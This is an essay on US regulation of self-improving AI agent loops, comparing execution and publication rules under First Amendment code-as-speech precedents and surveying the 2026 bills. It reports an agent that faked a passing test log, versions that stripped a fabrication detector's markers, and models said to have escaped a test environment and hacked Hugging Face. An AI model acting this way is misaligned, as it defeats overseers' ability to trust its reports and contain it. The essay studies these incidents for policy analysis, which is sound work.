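# Regulating the running of self-improving AI agents instead of the publication of their code

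## What a self-improving agent loop is, and what the law could forbid about it

A self-improving agent loop is a program in which an AI agent proposes changes to itself or its successor, tests them, keeps the better version and repeats. An AI agent here means a language model that can edit files, run commands and otherwise act through software tools, as well as produce text. Several research groups have built such loops and put the code online. Legislators fear that a loop might speed up, with each version better than the last at producing the next, until the people nominally in charge can no longer follow or stop it. Drafters of bills use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported in September that U.S. Representative Ro Khanna planned a federal ban on self-improving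 AI until safeguards exist. In December, a California senator proposed a temporary moratorium, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Lawmakers can regulate either publication or execution. A publication rule restricts distributing a loop's code, descriptions of it, or the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. An execution rule restricts running a loop, whoever wrote or published its code. The choice matters in American law because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and people write source code partly for other people to read.

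### One turn of the loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite was an improvement. Nobody can supply such proofs for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their loop starts with a language model that they rented from its developer. The model's weights never change during the run. A scaffold of ordinary source code gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The first scaffold was deliberately crude, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files.

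To make a change, the program gives another model the log of a coding task that the agent failed. That model describes one general improvement as an ordinary software ticket, and the agent carries out the ticket by editing its own source files. At first, the editing tool could only replace whole files, and the loop produced a version that could replace a chosen passage. Other changes had the agent attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt.

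Zhang and colleagues then tested each new version on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with hidden checks that show whether a fix works. They gave each version ten tasks, then fifty more if it could still edit code at all, and they gave the strongest versions another 140.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every new version that compiles and can still edit code, including versions that score worse than their parents. It uses the scores later, when it draws the next parent from its archive. Each agent gets a weight w = s × h, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) for an agent that solves a share α of its tasks, and h = 1/(1 + n) for an agent with n working offspring. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth gets about 0.05, so it can still be chosen. Four working offspring would cut the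 better agent's weight to 0.1, which shifts the search towards versions with fewer offspring. Keeping weaker versions turned out to be useful, since the best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents. A statute about programs that "retain only improvements" would therefore, read literally, not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The program then repeats. After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues estimate the running time at about two weeks and the cost at about $22,000.

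Most of that gain did not require self-improvement. In another version of the experiment, the original agent did all the rewriting and never benefited from the rewrites. This version reached 39.0%, so it gained 19 of the 30 points without improving the agent that did the rewriting, though its progress tapered off early. In the published pseudocode, the two versions differ by a single line. A third version, which kept only its most recent working agent instead of an archive, reached 23.0%.

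These figures are now out of date. By September 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard solved 97% of the tasks. Another solved 96.4% at ten cents a task, whereas Zhang and colleagues had paid about $350 to test one agent on sixty tasks.

### The loop on a single GPU

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is smaller and cheaper, and it improves a different thing, the training of a small language model. It gives an AI coding agent a working training set-up and leaves the agent to experiment overnight on one GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI training. The set-up has three main files. The agent may change anything in the file that contains the model and its training procedure, but it must not change the file that prepares the data and contains the scoring code. A human writes the third file, a page of instructions in plain English.

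Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the trained model uses to encode each byte of text held back from training, and lower is better. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it discards it and tries something else. Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night.

Karpathy gives no cost, but he tested autoresearch on an H100 GPU, and Willison, in *nanochat*, relays his figure of about $24 an hour for renting eight of them. At that rate, one H100 would cost about $3 an hour, or about $24 for eight hours, plus the cost of the coding agent.

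Kahn (2026) reported in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that, in a longer run, the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the changes sped up its training by 11%. Kahn rightly adds that this was not quite recursive self-improvement, because the agent was tuning a different and much weaker model. Autoresearch produces new weights for that model without changing the agent, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own scaffold, though not its model's weights. A definition that requires an AI to change *itself* covers the Darwin Gödel Machine but may well miss autoresearch, even though better training methods are what a laboratory would want for building a successor.

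Later systems have made the boundary harder to draw. The agent in *Hyperagents* (2026) can edit both how it does its tasks and how it generates improvements. Another agent, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem, so there is no separate "improvement run" for an inspector to find.

It is harder to say whether small loops matter for the most advanced AI. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed 77 successive records in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Four credited an AI agent alongside a human, and all four were real but fairly shallow improvements. METR warned against reading much into four cases, and noted that tricks which work on a tiny model may fail on a large one. However, a training method that a human contributor invented for the contest was later used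 in much larger commercial models. These findings, as of April 2026, are weak evidence either way about what a well-funded run could do.

### What is in the file, and what is not

The code that makes an agent loop repeat is almost trivial. Anthropic describes one common pattern, which sends an agent back to its task until the task is done, as "essentially a for loop", which beginning programmers learn early. The pseudocode of the Darwin Gödel Machine has about ten working lines. Karpathy's model and training code total about 630 lines of Python, according to Kahn, and a competent programmer could read them in an afternoon.

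The public code of the *Darwin Gödel Machine* does nothing until someone runs it. Starting it takes one short command, but the user must first supply paid access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, install software to isolate the experiments, and download the test problems. How well the code performs depends heavily on the model behind it. When Zhang and colleagues took the best scaffold from their run and changed only the model, it solved 33.0% of SWE-bench tasks with one model and 59.5% with another.

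Karpathy tells users to start their coding agent "and disable all permissions", which most naturally means switching off the prompts at which the agent would wait for human approval, since a loop that stopped to ask could not run all night. The repository for the Darwin Gödel Machine includes a warning that the software runs untrusted code written by a model, and that this code may behave destructively even without malice. Its developers ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits and little access to the outside.

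They had some reason to be careful. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account for general readers by one of the groups behind the system, describes an agent that faked a log showing that its code had passed tests the agent had never run. When the researchers set the loop to reduce such fabrications, some versions earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. One remedy is to put the test out of the agent's reach, as in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), where an external program that the agent cannot edit measures every result. None of this is visible in the few lines of code that repeat the loop, and the same code can run a contained experiment or a reckless one.

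Running a self-improving agent produces more code, which complicates any proposal to regulate the run and ignore the code. The best agent from the two-week experiment is itself a set of Python files, and anyone who has them can use the improvements with a newer model without repeating the search that found them. An execution rule that takes effect after a successful run, or that does not apply abroad, leaves those files as useful as before.

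### The acts a law could reach

A legislature could attach a prohibition to any of several acts, and each leaves something out.

| Act | An example | What a ban on this act alone would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A researcher drafts a loop and shows it to nobody | Every loop that already exists |
| Publishing | A programmer posts the files on a public site | Private copies, and the people who run them |
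| Possessing | A student keeps a downloaded copy on a laptop | Runs on a remote service by people who hold no copy |
| Running | A hobbyist starts the agent and goes to bed | The text, which stays in circulation |
| Running at scale | A company runs many agents across a data centre | Single-GPU runs such as autoresearch |
| Running with network access | An agent can reach the internet while it executes new code | Runs inside a sealed sandbox |

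Bans on writing or possessing an agent's code are the least promising option, because they would apply to people who have done nothing more than think, type or download. An execution rule, which governs running the code, can cover all runs or only those that meet a condition, called the trigger, such as using rented cloud compute, exceeding a certain scale or having network access.

Even a trigger that sounds simple, such as network access, needs careful definition. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had no internet access through its command tool, but the program around it had to contact the companies that supplied its models. A drafter would have to say whether "network access" refers to the agent or to the whole program. Thresholds based on scale have a similar problem. Karpathy, as Kahn quotes him, expects laboratories to have swarms of agents tune small models and then promote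 the best ideas to larger ones, so a run far below any threshold might still supply ideas to one far above it.

### The First Amendment terms

*Coverage* concerns whether an activity counts as speech under the First Amendment at all. Some activities that use words don't count, such as agreements between companies to fix prices, which courts punish without any free-speech test. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, an opinion article, argues that writing the code for a driverless car can be expressive but steering the car with that code is purely functional, so a law on operating the car raises no First Amendment issue. It also notes that federal appeals courts have found that code can receive protection. A law restricting an activity outside coverage ordinarily needs only a legitimate purpose and some reasonable connection to that purpose, a standard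 called rational-basis review.

If the activity is covered, a court looks at what the law targets. A *content-neutral* law is justified by something other than the ideas or message expressed, while a *content-based* law singles out speech for what it communicates. In Scientific American's example of outdoor concerts, a city may limit the volume of all amplified music but not of one genre alone. A ban on publishing "instructions for self-improving AI" looks content-based at first sight, because an official has to read a text to know whether the ban applies. The government would reply that it cares about what the code does when it runs, not the ideas in it. That reply is somewhat persuasive for working software but much less so for an essay describing how a loop works.

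The answer largely determines how strict a test the court applies. Content-based laws generally face *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and few laws survive. Content-neutral burdens on speech face *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied a test of this kind in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), when it upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Burning the card carried a message, but the government had a reason for keeping draft cards intact that was unrelated to that message.

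A *prior restraint* is a rule that forbids speech in advance or requires permission for it. Courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment after the speech, because a censor can keep the public from ever seeing what the dispute is about. A law requiring a licence to post a loop's code would invite the objection that it is a prior restraint, but a law requiring a licence to run the loop would invite it only if running the loop is itself a form of speech.

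A rule against running self-improving agents would be easier to defend in court than a rule against publishing their code, but it would cover less conduct. Someone who challenged it would still be free to write, post and discuss the code, and would have to persuade a court either that running the code is expression or that the ban burdens other people's expression too heavily. Both are harder to argue than a right to publish a file. But if publishing autoresearch stays lawful, for example, anyone can download its three files, and the first unlawful act is a command that somebody types at home, possibly on a machine they own.

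## What Junger, Corley and related cases held about publishing code

A legislature that wanted to keep those three files out of circulation would have to forbid people to post them. American judges have ruled on similar bans, first on encryption software and then on a program for unscrambling DVDs. Programmers tend to sum up the results as "code is speech", which is roughly right about whether the First Amendment covers code but omits who won the cases. The rulings come from federal appeals courts, each of which binds only the lower courts in its own region, and none of them concerned AI.

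### Bernstein's four pages

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and later translated the code into English instructions. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export it in any form, though it later dropped that requirement for the paper. The Commerce Department took over the rules in 1996. Under its rules, posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could open counted as export, but a printed copy of the same code needed no licence.

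Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to pass the application to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants who were refused could not go to court. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges held that this scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

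A computer cannot execute source code until a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine acts on. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, took this as a sign that programmers write source code partly for human readers, and she compared cryptographers' use of it to mathematicians' use of equations. The government argued that it was regulating only the software's function. Fletcher replied that, on this theory, even slight functionality would remove all protection, and that the theory would also reach speech once computers could respond to spoken commands, which she expected soon. In a footnote she noted that the Supreme Court had not begun its analysis of O'Brien's draft card burning by asking whether the flames kept him warm.

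The facts favoured Bernstein, because the Snuffle code he submitted left out the hash function it needed and so could not encrypt anything. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, a distinction Bernstein thought absurd and designed Snuffle partly to mock. The court struck down the rules because they made scientists ask permission to communicate, under a scheme with no real standards, no firm deadline and no judicial review. Fletcher stressed that the decision was narrow. The court did not hold that all software is expressive, took no position on object code, and did not decide whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral.

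Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because nearly everyone who acquires such code wants to encrypt messages and very few could read it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were invalid as applied to his own academic work, but would not have allowed a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion less than five months after issuing it, in a short order of 30 September (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999), so that a larger bench could rehear the case. That bench never ruled. Fletcher's reasoning binds no court, though other judges have used it.

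### Junger's course website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post his own encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997 export officials told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. They cleared the first chapter of his textbook, which included encryption code, but only in print. Junger never applied for a licence. He sued for the right to post his programs freely and lost in the trial court, which thought encryption code too functional to count as protected speech.

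In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a way of exchanging ideas about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. On this view, a program's function does not determine whether the First Amendment covers it, but the function matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting the program.

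The court held that the First Amendment covered Junger's programs, but it did not strike down the export rules or rule that he could post the programs. It pointed to intermediate scrutiny, the test from *O'Brien*, and accepted that national security could outweigh the interest in exchanging encryption code. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rules would reduce them, and the evidence so far did not settle the matter. Officials had meanwhile amended the rules, so the judges sent the case back for the trial court to examine the new version, including whether Junger could bring a facial challenge to it.

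### Corley, who lost

Film studios scramble the contents of DVDs so that only licensed players can show them. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed player and wrote DeCSS, a program that removes the scrambling so that anyone can copy the film. Johansen seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, wrote an article about DeCSS for its website and attached the program in both source and object code. He testified that leaving the code out would have been like running a story about a picture without the picture.

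Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids both breaking digital locks and trafficking in tools for breaking them. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to other copies. The Second Circuit upheld the whole order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).

The judges agreed with Corley that the First Amendment covers code. They reasoned that a recipe is still speech although it calls for an oven, and that instructions a person can understand are speech even if a machine will carry them out. But a cook has to read and understand a recipe and decide to act on it, while a computer can run a program at one click for someone who has not read any of the code. The judges therefore treated code as having an expressive part and a functional part, and asked which of them the law targeted.

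The statute applied to DeCSS because the program could make a computer unscramble a disc, regardless of what a reader might learn from the code, so the ban was content-neutral. The judges compared it to a ban on selling skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would not become a speech restriction just because some of the keys had slogans on them.

The court in Corley accepted that Congress could instead punish people who gained unauthorised access to films, so a ban on posting the program was arguably not necessary. But a law can pass intermediate scrutiny without being strictly necessary, and Corley had offered no workable way to stop the program's instant worldwide spread while restricting less of its expressive content. By the same reasoning, a ban on posting a self-improving agent's code would not fail merely because the legislature could have regulated running the agent instead.

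To the objection that a program harms nobody until someone runs it, Kaplan answered that a lock-breaking program, once online, is sure to find users, that every recipient can pass on perfect copies of both the program and the films, and that copyright owners can no longer trace the damage to a source and shut it off. The Second Circuit quoted this passage at length and relied on it. Much of the ruling therefore rests on an argument about one kind of tool.

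Kaplan treated links separately because someone who links to a page may not know everything on it. He required clear and convincing evidence that the person knew the program was on the linked page, knew that offering it was unlawful, and made the link in order to spread it. The appeals court upheld the order without deciding whether the First Amendment requires a test that strict.

### Kerr's padlock

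Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued that the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would turn all conduct into speech. Everything conveys information about itself, so a test based only on whether code conveys information about code would exclude nothing. The best way to explain a new padlock, he said, is to hand someone one to take apart, and robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery. Rozenshtein (2024), another law professor, quotes the passage at length in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* and agrees with it.

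The Second Circuit gave the best reply in a footnote. It said that a padlock and a program can both convey information, but only the program does so in a notation that people read. The judges added that if this brings most programs under the First Amendment, that is because programs convey so much information, which is no reason to deny them coverage.

The reply works for source code, because a programmer can quote a line of someone else's program, point out the mistake in it and answer with a better line, which nobody can do with a padlock. Kerr can still make the smaller objection that a test nearly every program passes rules out very little. Courts then have to distinguish between programs at the next stage, when they decide how much protection each one gets, and Corley lost at that stage.

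Fromer (2001), in *Constitutional Law*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the Junger ruling, proposed sorting code earlier, using the Supreme Court's existing test for symbolic acts such as displaying an altered flag. Under that test, the person must intend a particular message, and the audience must be likely to understand it. Junger's programs would pass, because he posted them to teach students who could read them. Code that a website sends to a browser to run without anyone looking at it would fail. The proposal's weakness is that the same file can serve both purposes. Karpathy's training code, for instance, is easy to study and ready to run.

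### Green's book and Huang's device

Two later rulings in a case called *Green* show how a court applies the distinction between function and expression when similar code appears in different forms. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, planned a book on security research with working examples of code that bypasses digital locks. Andrew Huang, an inventor, planned to sell a device that would let people save and edit protected high-definition video, and to publish the code inside it. Both feared prosecution under the copyright statute under which Corley had lost.

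*Green v. United States Department of Justice*, available on FindLaw, is the D.C. Circuit's first ruling in the case, from December 2022. The government conceded that code is expressive if its author writes it for somebody to read, and that Green could lawfully publish his book even if a reader could piece together a working tool from it. Green therefore faced no threat of prosecution and had no basis to sue. Huang did have a basis to sue, but the judges thought he would probably lose. They followed the Second Circuit in calling the statute content-neutral, and found that it easily survived intermediate scrutiny because his device would have defeated almost every system that protects video.

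The judges also rejected the argument that a ban is content-based whenever an official has to read the material to enforce it. Earlier that year, in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising*, the Supreme Court had called an ordinance content-neutral even though it treated signs differently depending on whether they advertised something nearby. Inspectors had to read a sign, but only to learn where the advertised thing was. Similarly, an official enforcing the copyright statute reads code only to find out what it does. A government defending a ban on working agent code could cite the judges' ruling directly.

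Green and Huang then dropped their individual claims and challenged the statute on its face. They lost again in the D.C. Circuit's *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). The judges described the trafficking ban as a ban on digital lock picks and adopted the government's comparison that selling tools for breaking into bookshops is not expression just because the burglars might then read the books. They said that trafficking in such tools is not inherently expressive, which is in slight tension with the concession two years earlier about readable code.

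The plaintiffs had also objected that the Librarian of Congress, who exempts some kinds of lock-breaking from the statute every three years, was acting as a censor. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because breaking a digital lock often has nothing to do with speech. The owner of a car or an alarm clock, for example, may do it to make a repair. The court upheld a system of permissions for using software, but this does not amount to approval for licensing the publication of code, since the exemptions cover only breaking a lock and do not extend to distributing the tools. The court also left people free to challenge the statute as applied to their own speech.

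### Why weights may be different

Most of this reasoning depends on code having human readers, and model weights have hardly any. Rozenshtein argues that code counts as speech only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one, and that weights fall well short because people use them to run models, not to exchange ideas. Someone who knows basic Python can follow the source code for a toy model, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from reading its weights.

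In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) draw the same line, between algorithms and model weights. Engineers write, criticise and refine the algorithms for training and running models, and learn similar ones in graduate courses, so the First Amendment probably protects them. Nobody discusses a model's weights parameter by parameter. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code and say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code. This overstates the ruling, because the judges had no evidence on the point and left it open.

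The Second Circuit's decision in Corley is a more serious obstacle to the comparison. The court found that experienced programmers can and often do read object code, and that a work can be speech however hard it is to read. A novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. Corley had posted DeCSS as both source and object code, and the court treated both as speech. None of these courts used Rozenshtein's balance to decide whether the First Amendment covers code. The Sixth Circuit held that code does not lose protection because it is functional, and it considered function only when weighing the government's interest.

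Still, a court could exclude weights without adopting his balance. Weights differ from object code, which a few people can read, and from the imagined novel, whose author chose the words. Researchers study weights by running the model or analysing it with other software, which is much closer to taking a padlock apart than to reading. Kerr's objection is therefore stronger against weights than it was against source code, which could be defended as a notation that people read.

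A publisher of weights could also argue that a digital photograph is a file of numbers that nobody reads, yet is plainly expressive. But software turns that file into the picture the photographer chose, while weights produce whatever the next user asks for. Rozenshtein himself offers a better analogy, the video game. He thinks the government could not ban the sale of a game even if its object code is not speech, because the ban would infringe the players' rights. He allows that people who use AI models may have similar rights, but argues that most of them use models over the internet and don't need the weights. That shows that a ban would burden few people, but it doesn't address those who cannot do their work without a private copy.

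Some weights are also scientific data, and the First Amendment protects scientific work. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to run models. This is convincing for a large commercial model, but less so for the tiny models that autoresearch trains for five minutes each, which are mainly of interest as experimental results. The distinction between readable algorithms and weights seems likely to hold for large models, though none of these cases decides it.

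### Applied to a scaffold

Under the reasoning of all three older cases, the Python files of autoresearch and the Darwin Gödel Machine are speech, and the government's concession to Green supports the same conclusion. Any rule against posting them would probably have to pass at least intermediate scrutiny. Whether it survived that scrutiny would depend on exactly what it forbade.

Courts would almost certainly strike down a ban on publishing research about self-improving agents, because it would cover papers and lectures, which have no functional part for the government to target. Mark and Scher, who favour classifying dangerous AI research, accept that classification would be a classic prior restraint and that the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. METR's handful of shallow improvements to a small model falls far short of such a threat.

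Coding agents make it harder than it was in 2001 to treat a text as mere description. An agent acts on Karpathy's page of English instructions much as a computer acts on a program. The Second Circuit noted that rudimentary software could already turn an English description into source code, and it expected that machines would increasingly be able to execute instructions written for people. But it distinguished a recipe from a program on the assumption that a recipe does nothing until a human understands it. A government lawyer could now argue that Karpathy's page, or even a sufficiently clear methods section, is as functional as DeCSS. Judges will probably resist that argument because, as Fletcher said of spoken commands, it would let the government restrain any instruction precise enough for a computer to follow. She thought Bernstein's English instructions were, if anything, closer to the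 core of free speech than his code. But her opinion is not binding, and the question is open.

Requiring a licence to post scaffolds would raise the same problem that defeated the encryption rules in the Ninth Circuit. The court took its standards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film-censorship case that requires a licensing scheme to have a short fixed deadline and quick judicial review, and requires the censor to go to court and carry the burden of proof. A bill can include those safeguards, but giving officials a clear standard for refusing a licence is harder, since nobody can yet say which published scaffold would be dangerous. Mark and Scher are more hopeful about licensing the release of finished models, where an agency would at least have something to test.

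The most defensible ban on source code would copy the statute under which Corley lost. It would forbid offering the public software designed primarily to make an agent rewrite itself without human approval, and it would leave papers alone. After *City of Austin*, a court would probably call such a ban content-neutral. The government would then have to defend it on the facts, which are much less favourable than they were for DVDs. DeCSS broke the encryption protecting other people's films. A self-improving run, so far, mostly produces a better bug-fixer or a faster way of training a small model, and where running the loop is lawful, it is hard to see what harm a ban on sharing the code prevents. A publication rule modelled on the DVD case therefore needs an accompanying rule that restricts running the code.

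Kaplan's argument about causation is also weaker for self-improving agents. Anyone with a disc could use DeCSS with a click, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine takes far more money and effort to run. Autoresearch is closer to DeCSS, but its code is so short that a capable agent could probably rebuild it from a published description. A ban on publishing the code might therefore fail the Sixth Circuit's standard, which requires the government to show that its rule would really reduce the harm. The encryption rules had the same gap, because anyone could print the code in a book and post it abroad. Judge Nelson counted the exemption for print in the government's favour, as evidence that officials were not trying to suppress ideas. Exempting papers from a ban on scaffold code would likewise make the ban look more neutral, but it would also make it less effective, because the papers would still spread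 the ideas needed to rebuild the code.

A ban on a packaged product is more likely to be upheld. Suppose a company sold an installer that started an unsupervised self-improving agent on the buyer's computer, and advertised it for that purpose to people who would never open the files. The installer would resemble Huang's device, Fromer's browser code, and the automatic trading program in *CFTC v. Vartuli*, which the Second Circuit denied First Amendment protection because its sellers told customers to follow its signals without thinking. The same code in a textbook would resemble Green's book, which even the government thought lawful.

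A limit on releasing the weights of large models is probably the easiest publication rule to defend, because a court might find that it does not restrict speech at all. The limit would not apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its improvements are all in readable Python.

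## Choosing which act to forbid: the bills of 2026

None of the seven main American proposals of 2026 would expressly forbid publishing code, according to descriptions by their sponsors and the press. All seven came after OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. The sponsors mostly want to control what large companies build and run. Not every proposal is an execution rule, however, because the usual verb is "develop", which can mean running a training job, writing the program that runs it, or both.

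### Becker's cap and waiting period

The clearest execution rule is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December with the backing of Attorney General Rob Bonta. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that a leading developer may devote to recursive self-improvement. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. Those labs would have to publish monthly reports on their use of computing power, which raises a separate question about compelled speech.

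Neither limit restricts writing or publishing code. An engineer at a covered lab could write a self-improving loop and post it online, and could even run it if the lab stayed under its cap.

The cap limits the computing used in each round of improvement, and the wait delays the next round. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every three months and uses each one to help build its successor. A one-month wait would stretch the cycle to four months, so the lab would produce three models a year instead of four. The wait would not slow a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its scaffold but keeps the same model.

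The cap is a share of a lab's computing power, so a lab that doubles its total may also double the amount it uses for self-improvement. The cap does little to limit searches on tiny models, which need so little computing power that a large lab could run thousands of nights of autoresearch without coming near any plausible cap. It is also unclear whether regulators could agree on how to measure the share.

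*California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published a day later by The San Francisco Focal, describes a more conditional bill. Under it, the emergency office could intervene only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or the developers' control of their systems. The office could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, make developers devote a percentage of their computing power to reducing risks, or delay the internal use of new models.

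A standing cap binds the labs from the first day, including labs whose loops turn out to be harmless. A conditional power does not restrict them until officials have evidence of acceleration, but once acceleration is under way, officials would have the least time to gather evidence and act. The monthly reports are presumably meant to help, but a month is a long time for a loop that Karpathy's users can run a hundred times in a night.

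### Newsom's recommendations

The recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November are broader and less definite. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that they would give the state power to cap the "development and use" of recursive self-improvement. "Use" plainly covers running a self-improvement loop. The state could also order a dangerous model to be shut down immediately in an emergency, and developers would need independent safety testing throughout training and deployment.

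These recommendations are not yet binding. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, but a power to cap it would amount to a ban only if officials set the cap at zero.

Newsroom America describes recursive self-improvement as a model's ability to design its own successor "without human input". A statute with those words would be easy to evade. A lab could have an employee click "approve" after each round, and even autoresearch starts from a page of instructions that a person wrote. The San Francisco Focal's later report on Becker's bill uses similar wording, describing AI that can improve itself "without human intervention". Its earlier report describes AI systems building more capable successors, without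 requiring that humans be absent. That broader wording would close the loophole but cover much more ordinary research, including the work of engineers who use an AI agent to write training code.

### What "develop" might include

On the same day as Becker, state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill that would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement technology. The bill is part of a package that, according to KTVU, also covers human oversight, safety standards and plans for emergency shutdowns. Another measure in the package would have outside evaluators continuously oversee AI development.

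A pause on "development" could be a rule against running code, but it could also apply to a graduate student who writes a better version of the Darwin Gödel Machine and never runs it. The pause would then restrict writing, the act the First Amendment protects most securely. McNerney could avoid this problem by banning the *running* of a program that trains or modifies an AI system. That ban would still stop a lab, but it would not apply to the student.

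Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act has a similar gap. It was still a plan at the end of September, when he shared a summary with CNBC. As Stan relays it, the bill would ban recursively self-improving models and any model that alters its own main goals, its confinement or the means of switching it off. The ban would last until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency gave its approval. This describes a kind of model without specifying what a person must do with one to break the law. It may also fail to cover scaffolds, since the model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine never changed.

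The proposed agency would license both training and deployment, focusing on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would place independent auditors inside every frontier lab and set standards for test environments and for air gaps, which physically separate a computer from other networks. Khanna's criminal penalties, which are more specific than his ban, would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Karpathy's advice to "disable all permissions" describes something close to the first offence, but that offence would not cover a hobbyist who follows the advice at home, because it applies only to employees.

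The most severe proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, says that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent systems, which covers a student as well as a company. Anyone who attempted to violate the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and an offending company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the government dissolves it.

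The definition of superintelligence covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and also a system that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet that test. Because the definition includes easily modified systems, an ordinary model might be illegal to deploy if a scaffold that anyone can download would raise it to the forbidden level, even if its developer had never used the scaffold. And since companies often deploy a model by letting people download its weights, the ban may be partly a publication rule.

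The bill would separately pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that this means systems trained using 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies building or selling such systems would then need a charter from the department.

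Published accounts differ on whether the bill bans AI systems that can modify themselves. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the ability to modify their own functions. Stan reports that the official section-by-section summary treats this ability as a warning sign. If Roll Call is right and the ban has no minimum scale, it covers the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is designed to modify its own functions. If Stan is right, the ability only prompts closer scrutiny. The bill should state which reading is correct, because violations carry 20 years in prison.

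The sponsors may have narrowed the ban as they drafted it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, listed systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those to be banned. Under the later summary, the new department would instead supervise the removal of that capability.

In March, Sanders had introduced a bill aimed at an earlier step. It would "impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers" (U.S. Senate, 2026). That avoids any argument about whether code is speech, but it would not stop anyone from running a self-improvement loop on an existing computer.

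### Stopping a model, or asking about it

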